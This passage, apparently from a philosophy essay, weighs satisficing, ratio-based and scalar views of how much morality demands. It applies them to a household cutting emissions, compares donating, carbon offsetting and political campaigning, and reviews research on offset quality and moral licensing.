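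This explanation may look circular, since we often decide whether to blame someone by first asking whether he did wrong. Chappell starts instead with blame, which he finds easier to understand than wrongness. He thinks there is a clear difference between blaming someone slightly and not blaming him at all. But his theory doesn't supply a number for the ceiling. To set it at 35 instead of 135, we would already need to know that a decent household gives up beef but may keep its car. Chappell accepts that our judgements about the ceiling can help to settle how much concern is adequate, but that makes the theory less useful to a shopper who doesn't know whether keeping the car is acceptable.

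The formula also runs into trouble when people don't know which act is better. Another commenter imagined two equally easy acts, one with far better results, where finding out which is better would take enormous effort. Choosing between two chocolate bars can be like this. As written, the formula makes it wrong to pick the worse bar, because picking the better one takes no more willpower. Chappell replied that the formula concerns what is objectively permissible, and that we should use expected good when judging people by their evidence. By that standard, the two bars are equally good choices for someone who knows nothing about them. Researching them is a third option, but the effort it takes may be above the ceiling.

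### Marathons

Chappell thinks the most serious objection to his view concerns hobbies. Training for a marathon takes willpower, and there is usually some way to do more good with the same effort. Suppose the household takes A to C and then spends 100 units of willpower on marathon training. It could have used those units to give up the car, so his view implies that the training is wrong, even though spending the same evenings on the sofa would not have been.

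In reply, Chappell suggests looking at policies for a whole life. Skipping one marathon to do something useful may be no harder than running it, but skipping it as the first step towards never making an effort for anything except morality could be very hard. Even people who don't see it as a first step may find constant moral constraints increasingly wearing. Chappell accepts that anyone who would find such a life just as easy ought to live it, because other people's lives matter more than hobbies.

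He calls this reply promising but not decisive. It doesn't cover a runner who misses one season to learn to manage without her car and takes up running again the following year, since she wouldn't be starting a life without hobbies. The reply also doesn't explain why training should be worse than lying on the sofa. This problem arises because, under the rule against waste, any willpower a person is prepared to use for any purpose counts as available for doing good.

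### Slater's objections

In 2020 Slater argued that the rule against waste is too strict even when people are trying to be kind. On Mother's Day, you might take your mother to your favourite restaurant or to hers. Both outings take the same effort, but going to hers would produce slightly more happiness overall. If staying at home is permissible, Chappell's view implies that you may stay at home or take her to her favourite restaurant, but you may not take her to yours.

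Weber describes a similar case about charity. You are about to give away all your savings and are choosing between two charities. The first would do slightly more good, but the second is researching an illness that your mother spent her career trying to eradicate. Few people would condemn you for choosing the second.

A satisficer could reply, as Slater notes, that these choices are minor wrongs that deserve no criticism. That reply doesn't fit Chappell's view, because he explains wrongness in terms of blame. If nobody with adequate concern for others would hesitate to give to the medical charity, his theory implies that the gift is permissible.

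He might say instead that giving to the medical charity takes slightly less willpower, so the two gifts aren't equally burdensome. But Weber points out that if differences that small count, a rescuer would be allowed to save two people from a fire and leave a third because she doesn't particularly like him. Saving all three would be a little more burdensome than saving two.

Slater's later paper turns this into a recipe for cases in which any view of this kind permits something terrible. It needs three options:

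1. Do nothing, which is permissible because helping would be too hard.
2. Make a great effort and do a little good.
3. Make a very slightly greater effort and do far more good.

The rule against waste compares an act only with alternatives that take no more effort, so it permits doing less good to avoid even slightly more effort. Suppose that in Horton's case, saving the second child would also mean catching her cold. The rule would then permit you to lose both arms saving one child and leave the other to die to avoid the cold.

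Weber gives a version that involves murder. A bear trap has caught your leg, and a trolley is about to hit a group of people. You can free yourself only by losing the leg. You could then stop the trolley by hobbling to a nearby bridge and pushing a heavy man in front of it, or by hobbling a little further and pushing a sandbag instead. Morality doesn't require you to lose your leg to save the group. But if you do free yourself, Chappell's formula permits you to kill the man to spare yourself a few painful steps.

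Maximizing consequentialism also permits some murders, but its defenders can say that those murders lead to the best outcome. Slater points out that a satisficer can't say this, because the satisficer's own theory ranks the sandbag option above the murder.

The household can face a much milder case of the same kind. Giving up beef and the car takes 110 units of willpower and averts 700 units of harm, the most the household can avert for that effort. Chappell's formula therefore permits the household to stop there and keep taking its long flight, although dropping the flight would avert another 250 units of harm for only 20 more units of willpower.

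### Ways to repair the view

Chappell says that the ceiling on required effort should depend on the situation, so that nobody may do only a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. This is easy in Mulgan's original case. Anyone would blame a man who shot Bob because the sandbag was heavy, so the ceiling can be high enough to require pushing it. It is harder in the bear trap case, because a ceiling high enough to require using the sandbag would also require you to lose your leg.

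Slater considers comparing each act with others that take roughly the same effort. Suppose that giving any amount up to £99 feels about as hard as giving £50, but giving £100 feels noticeably harder. A gift of £50 saves one child, £100 saves two, and any amount in between saves one and pays for small extras such as toys. If you make the comparison once, starting from £50, you must give £99 but needn't add the pound that would save a second child. If you must repeat the comparison after each increase, you may have to keep giving until you have very little left.

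He then tries a rule that forbids people only from passing up *significantly* more good for a similar effort. If "significantly" means a large proportion, the rule allows you to kill Bob when the trolley carries a thousand people, because his life is a tiny fraction of the good you do. If one life is always significant, a generous donor must keep giving whenever a little more would save somebody, while a person who gives only the minimum may stop.

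Slater finds it more promising to require the better act when the ratio of extra good to extra effort is high enough. This view would easily require someone to walk a few more steps to save a life. But he imagines a woman who hates Bob and has always dreamed of shooting someone in such a situation. She would lose her legs whether she took the path to the gun or the path to the sandbag. Turning away from the gun would take her so much willpower that the extra good would no longer justify the extra effort, so the revised view would let her shoot Bob because she wants to so badly.

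Chappell's general answer to malice is that no decent person wants to harm others for its own sake, so the ceiling on effort rises enough to cover resisting that desire. But the woman can resist it by staying where she is. His formula would make the shooting wrong only if the ceiling covered the effort of reaching the sandbag, and then she would have to sacrifice her legs even though someone who liked Bob would not have to.

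This problem doesn't arise if we measure how much effort the act would take a typical person, because most people don't long to shoot Bob. Slater objects that this measure also removes one of the main reasons for caring about effort, which was that morality makes demands on a particular person's will.

A better reply appeals directly to blame. In his essay on deontic pluralism, Chappell argues that killing usually shows a worse will than letting die, because a killer is normally vividly aware of his victim, whereas we hardly notice most of the people we could save through charity. Someone who pushes a man off a bridge to avoid walking a few more steps shows far too little concern for him, even if she has just lost a leg. This reply gives the right answer, but it has to overrule the formula, which still permits her to push him.

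The same reasoning partly excuses the shopper. She has never seen the people her exhaust may harm, so driving to work needn't show much ill will. Her driving may show more if she learns what a flood has done to a particular family and then never thinks about them again.

### Weber's test of moral efficiency

Weber thinks it is a mistake to set a ceiling on effort at all. He argues that Chappell's view requires too much of people below that ceiling. Weber imagines that he has a spare bouquet because of a billing error. His elderly neighbour would enjoy it a little, but the weather is bad and he is comfortable in his chair. Taking her the bouquet would be easy and do some good, so Chappell's view makes it wrong for him to stay in the chair. Weber thinks staying there is far too trivial to deserve moral blame.

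If morality could never require a burden above a fixed ceiling, it would sometimes require too little. Suppose you are stuck on a railway track in front of a crowded express train, and can save yourself only by blowing the train up. Letting it hit you is about as great a burden as there could be, but Weber thinks you must. He concludes that there is no fixed limit on the burden morality can require.

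His alternative, ratio satisficing utilitarianism, compares the good an act does with the burden it adds. An act is permissible if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. No alternative does more good for the same burden or less.
2. No more burdensome alternative does enough extra good to justify its extra burden.

To check the second condition, he calculates

(good done by the alternative − good done by the act) ÷ (burden of the alternative − burden of the act).

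If the result reaches a certain threshold, the person must do better. Weber doesn't say what the threshold should be. He acknowledges that his view has the same structure as Scheffler's prerogative, but he bases it on when people deserve blame, so he can still agree with maximizers about what people have most reason to do.

The table compares the two views, with Chappell's ceiling at 35 and Weber's threshold at 5, still treating burdens as pure willpower.

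| Options taken | Willpower | Harm averted | Chappell's ceiling | Weber's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 30 | 550 | Wrong | Wrong |
| A, B, C | 35 | 600 | Permissible | Permissible |
| A, D | 110 | 700 | Permissible | Wrong |
| A, B, C, E | 115 | 620 | Wrong | Wrong |
| A, C, D | 115 | 750 | Permissible | Wrong |
| A, B, D | 130 | 950 | Permissible | Wrong |
| A, B, C, D | 135 | 1,000 | Permissible | Permissible |
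| A, B, C, D, E | 215 | 1,020 | Permissible | Permissible |

Weber's view is more sensible about a household that gives up its car. It still requires the household to drop the flight, which averts 12.5 units of harm per unit of willpower, and to keep its phones longer, which averts 10 per unit, since doing something hard doesn't excuse the household from doing something much easier.

Taking A to C and then tracing suppliers is wrong on both views, but a small change in the numbers would reverse Chappell's verdict. If tracing took 74 units of willpower instead of 80, the total would be 109, one unit less than giving up beef and the car. The household could do nothing better with 109 units, so its efforts would be supererogatory under Chappell's formula. They would still be wrong under Weber's, because one more unit of willpower could avert 80 more units of harm.

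Someone who spends great effort on tiny reductions should therefore usually redirect the effort rather than increase it. But the household could also satisfy both theories by keeping its car and giving up the tracing. That would leave 20 more units of harm, and it is hard to see how doing less could make the household blameless. Its current plan is inefficient, but blaming it seems unfair when nobody blames its neighbours, who stopped after A to C.

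Weber's view also shares some problems with earlier views. If using willpower counts as a burden, the woman who hates Bob may still be permitted to shoot him. And because the threshold is fixed, the shopper must keep making small swaps as long as each does enough good. Ulla Wessels suggests a "bulk discount", a threshold that rises with the burdens a person already bears, but Weber thinks this is unnecessary because further sacrifices usually become more burdensome.

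### Better and worse without right and wrong

Tracing suppliers after taking A to C does more good than stopping there, but less than giving up the car. Scalar consequentialism only ranks acts as better or worse, so on this view we don't need to decide whether tracing suppliers is also wrong. In *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* (2006), Norcross argues that morality makes no demands at all. *Right and Wrong* (2024), which assesses Norcross's later book on the subject, describes this as "demoralising" ethical theory, since it drops the categories of obligatory, permissible and impermissible acts.

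Suppose people must give 10 percent of their income to charity. Smith is deciding between 9 and 10 percent, and Jones between 11 and 12. If the line between right and wrong matters, Smith's decision should seem more important. But if the difference is $5,000 in each case, Jones's $5,000 can do as much good as Smith's. Norcross argues that a utilitarian would therefore try equally hard to persuade each of them to give more.

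He thinks any line would be arbitrary, including the one that maximizers draw just below the best act. We single out the winner of a race, but we also give medals to the first three runners, and could have honoured some other number. With a line at A to C, the household moves from wrong to right by keeping its phones longer, which averts 50 units of harm, but giving up the car, which averts eight times as much, counts as optional.

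Drawing the line between good and bad outcomes doesn't help. Norcross imagines two gods who will each toss a coin to choose which world to create, unless you persuade them otherwise. Bart is choosing between a very slightly bad world and a very slightly good one, and Lisa is choosing between a slightly good world and a spectacularly good one. If you have time to talk to only one of them, you should talk to Lisa, even though only Bart might create a bad world.

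Critics often object that a ranking doesn't show people what to do. Chappell reports Slote's reply that it gives plenty of guidance to anyone who prefers better acts to worse ones. It doesn't help a person who only wants to do the minimum, but that may be a fault in the person. But the shopper isn't necessarily trying to do the minimum. She may want to know whether she can keep visiting her father by car without deserving reproach, which she can't learn from the ranking.

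Dropping requirements may not make the theory less demanding either. Case argues in *Rethinking Demandingness* that neither satisficing nor scalar consequentialism is less demanding than maximizing consequentialism. On the scalar view, as on the maximizing one, giving up the car would be better than keeping it, though the household is never required to give it up.

Chappell argues that the three views don't conflict because they concern different things. The scalar view is about how strong our reasons are, since we have more reason to do an act the more good it does. The maximizing view is about which act we have most reason to do, and the satisficing view is about what we must do to avoid blame. It would be absurd to get upset about losing a penny in Utopia, but it would still have been better not to lose it.

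This gives Chappell an answer to Norcross. If another $1,000 takes Smith over the line, it can change whether Smith deserves blame without making the money more useful to the poor. Norcross had considered explaining wrongness in terms of punishment or blame, but thought this was circular, because saying that people *ought* to punish someone already assumes an idea of wrongness. Chappell replies that deserving blame differs from blame being useful to express. A trickster demon might reward us for criticising someone who had acted perfectly, but she still wouldn't deserve the criticism.

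On this combined view, the household can have most reason to give up its car and still deserve no blame for keeping it. The view is harder to defend in the case of the household that traces its suppliers. Its scalar part ranks that household above the neighbours who stopped after A to C, while its satisficing part implies that only the household acts wrongly. Someone who accepts both parts has to explain why the better choice deserves blame and the worse one doesn't. Chappell also thinks that no further standard determines how far above the minimum people should aim. If the minimum is A to C, the shopper must decide for herself whether to give up the car as well.

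## Whether the effort is better spent on giving, offsetting or politics

A shopper who wants to do more than the minimum could give money to a charity, pay to offset her emissions, or campaign for a bus service, rather than starting with her own car use.

Lichtenberg compares two things someone in an American suburb could do. She could send $100 to Oxfam, or she could make an equal sacrifice to cut her emissions or buy fewer sweatshop goods. Going without usually saves money, so Lichtenberg counts only the net sacrifice. For a person who goes through August without air-conditioning, that is the discomfort minus the saving on the electricity bill.

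Critics say aid can weaken local economies, encourage corruption or never reach the people it is meant for. The economist William Easterly objects to Singer's pond analogy because a donor can't pull out a distant child herself and has to rely on intermediaries, who may answer to nobody. It is also obvious how to rescue a drowning child, but not how to end chronic poverty. Lichtenberg accepts that much aid fails, but thinks only "willful ignorance" could lead anyone to conclude that donors can achieve nothing. She tentatively concludes that, for a given amount of effort, people are more likely to make a difference by giving aid than by avoiding harm.

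But as with Kagan's chickens, an unlikely effect can matter as much as a likely one if it is large enough. To compare aid with abstaining, we need to know how much good each does on average.

John, Askell and Wilkinson estimate in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting* that one passenger's return flight from London to Bangkok will cause about a thousandth of a death this century. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, a $100 donation saves a fiftieth of a life, as much as about 20 such flights destroy. Both figures are rough, and the first leaves out every harm except death, but they would have to be badly wrong for the flight to matter more than the donation. Staying at home still prevents the flight's share of harm, and if the ticket costs $1,000, donating the fare also saves a fifth of a life.

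### A donation in place of a flight

Suppose the household can also make a donation, G, that prevents 500 units of harm to other people for a burden of 10. This harm is separate from the 1,700 units linked to the household's own life.

| Options taken | Burden | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 35 | 600 |
| G, B, C | 35 | 800 |
| G, A, C | 25 | 850 |
| G, A, B | 40 | 1,050 |
| G, A, B, C | 45 | 1,100 |

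If morality can't require a burden of more than 35 units, the best set is now G, A and C. The household donates, gives up beef, keeps its phones longer and goes back to taking its long flight. It has 10 units to spare, which is too few to give up the flight, since that takes 20.

Only a cap on total sacrifice has this result. A maximizing consequentialist would require the donation and options A to D, and a cut-off of 5 would require the donation and options A to C. So people who say they may fly because they give to charity are assuming that there is a limit to the total sacrifice required of them and that giving counts towards it.

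The effect grows if the household can donate more than once. Three donations at the same burden, plus the phones, would prevent 1,550 units of harm for exactly 35 units of burden, and the household could go back to eating beef too. But later donations would probably be more burdensome than the first, which would limit the effect.

Someone who thinks the household has a duty not to harm people may reject the exchange, because the flight harms some people and the donation helps others. A man who breaks his neighbour's window can't make up for it by giving to a hospital. One way to reflect this objection is to give extra weight to harm that the household causes. The exchange adds 250 units of that harm and prevents 500 units of other harm, so it fails if harm the household causes counts for more than twice as much as other harm. Another way is to apply the cap only to helping, so that the household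 owes A to C no matter how much it gives away.

The second approach fits the broken window better, but a flight isn't much like one, because its effects are spread so widely that nobody can say who bears them. It may make more sense to question the cap. There was no particular reason to set it at 35, and raising it to 45 would let the household do everything in the table.

### Paying to cancel emissions

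Offsetting promises to avoid this conflict by removing the harm itself. People can offset by sequestration, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air, for example by planting trees. They can also offset by forestalling, which stops somebody else from emitting it, for example by paying for a wind farm that replaces a coal plant. Baras (2022), in *Carbon Offsetting*, sets out an argument based on the work of the philosopher John Broome:

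1. Emitting and then offsetting has the same net result for the climate as not emitting.
2. With emissions, the net result is what matters morally.
3. So, other things being equal, emitting and offsetting is morally equivalent to not emitting.

If this is right, the average American can go on emitting more than 14 tonnes a year for about $210.

Baras rejects both premises, but thinks the failures of the first are more serious in practice. Coal and oil left in the ground would have kept their carbon there for millions of years, while trees release most of theirs within a century or so. A project may also lack "additionality", meaning it would have gone ahead without the buyer's money, or cause "leakage", as when loggers kept out of one forest move to the next. Most offsets also take effect after the emissions they are supposed to cancel. Lufthansa has offered its passengers an immediate reduction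 for €770 a tonne, or one ten years later for €20.

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had issued about a fifth of all carbon credits. Each credit is supposed to represent a one-tonne reduction in emissions. The studies compared the projects with similar places or households outside them, with the same project before it sold credits, or with values from published research. Less than 16 percent of the credits represented real reductions. The figure was 68 percent for destroying HFC-23, a potent industrial gas, 25 percent for protecting forests, and 11 percent for efficient cooking stoves. The studies found no statistically significant reduction from wind farms.

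*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 forest projects using six independent evaluations. Deforestation appears to have slowed in 36 of them, although the reduction was statistically clear in only 12. Altogether, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported, partly because developers had based their predictions of losses on other forests that were easier to reach and so more likely to be cut down.

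The typical project overstated its effect by a factor of only about four. The factor for all projects combined was higher because some of the projects that sold the most credits also overstated their effect the most. According to the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*, nine projects accounted for much of the excess. A credit bought at random is more likely to come from a project that issued many, so the higher figure is the better guide for a buyer.

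In *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025) reach a similar conclusion from a wider review. They found that the most popular programmes often overestimated their effect by a factor of five to ten or more. They would phase out most credits except those for permanent removal, according to the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's *Carbon offsets have failed for 25 years* (2025).

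Baras points out that a buyer could in principle make up the shortfall by buying extra credits. At 16 percent, the American would need just over six credits for each tonne, which would raise her bill from $210 to about $1,300 a year. But 16 percent is an average over good and useless projects. If her money goes to a wind farm that would have been built anyway, buying six credits instead of one still doesn't reduce emissions.

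Even a poor offset can be a reasonable gift. Suppose the household takes on one unit of burden to buy credits that promise to cancel all 250 units of harm from its flight but cancel only 16 percent of it. The credits prevent 40 units of harm, which is more per unit of burden than giving up beef. The other 210 units remain, so the household can't claim that its flight did no harm. If it only wants its money to do good, the donation is better, because it prevents 50 units per unit of burden.

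### When the people helped are not the people harmed

John and colleagues argue that offsets wouldn't make a wrongful flight permissible even if they worked exactly as promised. They compare Nikita, who flies to Thailand on holiday and pays for trees, with Marvin, who burns down a house with a family of six inside and then pays for fire safety in poor countries. Marvin's donation prevents at least as many similar deaths as he causes. Nobody thinks the donation makes the fire permissible, because it does nothing for the family.

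Nikita, like Marvin, harms some people and helps others, even though her trees take up as much gas as her flight releases. Weather is chaotic, and small changes in the air grow until storms form at different times and places. Emissions over the Atlantic in May and new trees in the Congo in June will change the weather in different ways. Decades later, some people will die in storms that would otherwise have missed them, and others will survive who would otherwise have died.

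The trouble with this argument is that it applies to almost everything. If moving a few kilograms of gas is enough to redirect storms, people who stay at home and heat their houses redirect them too. Barry and Cullity, in *Another Shake of the Bag*, distinguish between affecting who is harmed and making anyone's prospects worse. Someone who shakes the bag before a lottery draw may change who wins, but everyone's chance stays the same. Likewise, if Nikita's offset works fully and promptly, nobody faces a greater risk because she flew, whereas Marvin's victims clearly do face a greater risk because of what he did.

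This is a good reply, but it may permit too much. If one bottle of water in a city is poisoned, and a man removes it and poisons another at random, he hasn't raised anyone's risk. Yet he has surely done something terrible to whoever drinks from the second bottle. John and colleagues object that views based on risk go wrong in cases roughly like this. They also argue that anyone who accepts carbon offsetting must either let people offset any wrong, however serious, or draw an implausibly sharp line between wrongs that can and can't be offset.

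Other philosophers disagree about how much it matters that offsetting changes who is harmed. Luke Elson argues that shifting harm from some people to others is not objectionable if the total doesn't increase. *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* answers that the delay before an offset takes effect can increase the risk, and that not emitting is a defensible default anyway. According to Berkey's *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, Orri Stefánsson concludes that we have more reason to give the money to highly effective charities, since offsetting doesn't protect the people put at risk. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) replies that an offset may protect some of those people from some of the risk. If so, it partly fulfils a duty owed to them in particular, which a gift to a more effective charity would not.

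The type of offset may also matter. In forestalling, the buyer goes on emitting and pays someone else not to. This is similar to the scheme on a spoof website called CheatNet, which invited people who had cheated on their partners to pay someone else to stay faithful. Barry and Cullity think sequestration will often make an emission permissible and forestalling typically won't, though Berkey (2024), in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, is sceptical.

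Offsetting looks worse still for forced labour. Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so removing a tonne anywhere can lower the same risks that emitting a tonne raised, whereas forced labour harms particular people. If the shopper buys a shirt from a factory that locks its workers in and then donates to a campaign in another country, the seamstress is still locked in. Donating to a union at the same factory would come closer because it might help her, but it would compensate for the harm rather than avoid it.

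Some people who eat meat donate to charities that improve conditions on farms. The donation may spare many hens from cages, but it doesn't help the chicken the donor eats or the one a farm raises to replace it. A consequentialist can approve of eating chicken and donating if the hens gain more than the chickens lose, but will add that the donor could have given up chicken too. For someone who thinks that animals have rights, the combination is much closer to what Marvin did.

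### Whether an optional sacrifice must be made well

When a sacrifice is more than morality requires, people often assume that they can make it however they like. Horton's case of the collapsing building, in which saving either one child or both will cost you your arms, suggests otherwise. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, sets out the puzzle that follows:

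1. It is permissible to save neither child.
2. It is wrong to save only one.
3. So if you aren't going to save both, you ought to save neither.

The conclusion is awful, since it tells a rescuer who dislikes one of the children to let both die.

Horton's solution is that a person who is willing to lose her arms to save one child can no longer cite that loss as a reason not to save both, so it would be wrong for her to do nothing. Pummer sees two difficulties with this. If being willing to make a sacrifice makes it obligatory, then nobody who actually makes a sacrifice to help others goes beyond duty. Generous people also end up with stricter duties than others. If two people both stood back and kept their arms, only the one who had been willing to help would have acted wrongly.

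Pummer instead denies that the third claim follows from the first two. The inference relies on the principle that if one of your remaining options is permissible and the other is wrong, you should choose the permissible one. This often works. For example, if you aren't going to say something nice, you should say nothing rather than something nasty. But suppose you could save a hundred children by pressing a button that drops you into a pit of burning coals. A second button would also drop you into the pit and save the hundred children, but it would save another child's foot as well. You needn't press either button, but it would be wrong to press the first when you could press the second. The principle then implies that if you won't press the second, you ought to let the hundred children die, which is absurd.

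Pummer concludes that you must save both children or neither, but may save one if you aren't going to save both. *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation* likewise treats Horton's case as an apparent counterexample to the idea that you must take the only permissible option left.

This helps with the case of the household that takes A to C and then traces its suppliers. It seemed to be acting wrongly, while its neighbours, who stopped after A to C, did not. On Pummer's view, the household should put the effort to better use or save itself the trouble, but if it isn't going to redirect the effort, it may go on tracing, and nobody should tell it to stop where its neighbours did.

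Pummer and Horton both apply the idea to charity. It would be wrong to lose your arms saving one child if you could lose them saving five others instead, even though the one child would then die. They think it can likewise be wrong to give money to a charity that saves a few strangers when the same sum could save many. Other philosophers dispute this, and it holds only when other things are equal. Someone choosing between donating and tracing suppliers might argue that they aren't equal, because tracing reduces the household's own part in forced labour. This defence is harder to make when choosing between two charities that treat the same disease.

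The puzzle matters less for option G than for the car, because option G prevents 500 units of harm for a burden of 10 and is probably morally required anyway.

### Making it easier for everyone

Politics can make giving up a car less of a burden, which donations and offsets don't do. Lichtenberg's example of San Francisco's plastic bag ban showed how a law can spare people the need for research and self-control. She adds that once large cars go out of fashion, a person loses no standing by driving a small one, and that people who act together enjoy a sense of solidarity and can see their efforts succeed.

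Shops, canteens and hospitals can do some of this without a law. When university cafeterias in England doubled the vegetarian share of the meals they offered, vegetarian sales rose by at least 40 percent (Garnett et al., 2019), and diners didn't have to find a new restaurant or learn to cook.

The campaign for a bus to her father's village would burden the shopper by 150 units and have a one-in-ten chance of letting 20 households give up their cars. Suppose the bus then runs for ten years, and living without a car burdens each household by 30 units a year. In expectation, the campaign would avert 8,000 units of harm and add 600 units to her neighbours' burdens. That is a net gain of about 49 units per unit of her own burden, almost the same as the donation achieves and far more than the four units she gets by giving up her own car.

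The result depends on a guess about the campaign's chance of success. If that chance were one in a hundred, the campaign would bring about five units per unit of burden, one tenth of what the donation does. Nobody can estimate such chances accurately, and campaigners have a motive to be optimistic. But the bus would also help people without cars, whom the calculation leaves out.

### Buying things as a signal

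A campaign needs other people, and each may be waiting for somebody else to begin. Lawford-Smith bases a duty to shop ethically on this problem. She doubts that a single purchase usually affects the harm enough to require a boycott. But consumers could change a good deal together, so she argues that they should each take steps towards forming a group that can act. The first step is to signal that they are willing to cooperate if enough others are. Later steps include persuading people, turning their promises into action, and agreeing on how the group will make decisions.

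A signal works only if people believe it. Lawford-Smith imagines a woman wearing a T-shirt about cutting her emissions, which seems less impressive once you see activists around the corner giving the shirts away. Buying the more expensive ethical product in public, or refusing the less ethical one, is more convincing because it requires a sacrifice. Likewise, asking for a vegan meal in a town with no vegan cafés is better evidence of commitment than eating at a vegan café in a city full of them.

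An obvious objection is that if boycotting sweatshops is too burdensome to be required for the workers' sake, it seems just as burdensome when done as a signal. Lawford-Smith replies that we should compare the burden with what it can achieve. A group of consumers could do far more than one boycotter, so a sacrifice that is out of proportion to the direct effect of one person's boycott may be proportionate when the boycott is a signal.

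How much this adds depends on how many people follow the example. She expects the effect to grow exponentially, as each person who changes influences others. That happens only if each one persuades at least one more on average. If ten people who give up beef persuade two others between them, and those two are equally persuasive, the chain soon dies out, and the total effect is only 25 percent more than the original ten's. If they persuade five, it doubles. Even a doubling would be important for the car, raising the return from four units to eight.

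The argument is also a poor guide to what the shopper should do in her own kitchen, because it covers only what other people can see. She signals nothing by cooking lentils alone, and nobody would notice her tracing suppliers unless she talked about it. The argument can even favour a more burdensome act over an easier one that does the same good, because the burden makes the signal credible.

### Whether one good act leads to another

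Some people worry that careful shoppers will feel they have done their part and lose interest in politics, while others hope that shopping carefully will get people interested in it. Psychologists call the tendency to behave worse after doing something good "moral licensing", and any effect of one act on later ones "spillover".

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Irene Blanken and colleagues, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants. People who had done or recalled something good then behaved worse than a control group by an average of 0.31 standard deviations, which means the average person among them behaved worse than about 62 percent of the control group. The true effect is probably smaller, because published studies found larger effects than unpublished ones.

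Alexander Maki and colleagues (2019) conducted a meta-analysis of 22 studies of environmental behaviour. Encouraging people to do one green thing slightly strengthened their intention to do another (by 0.17 standard deviations), but had almost no effect on what they actually did (−0.03) or on their support for policies (−0.01). These results suggest that recycling neither turns people into activists nor discourages them from becoming activists.

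The clearest evidence of crowding out comes from Japan. In survey experiments with more than 14,000 people, Seth Werfel (2017) randomly chose some to report what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Those people were then less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among people who had done more. But both groups had already made their efforts to save energy, so the experiments tested the effect of thinking about those efforts just before a question about tax, not of making them.

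The shopper may be less inclined to sign a petition for the bus if somebody asks her just after she has listed everything she gave up this year. On an ordinary day, having eaten lentils for dinner will probably not affect whether she signs.
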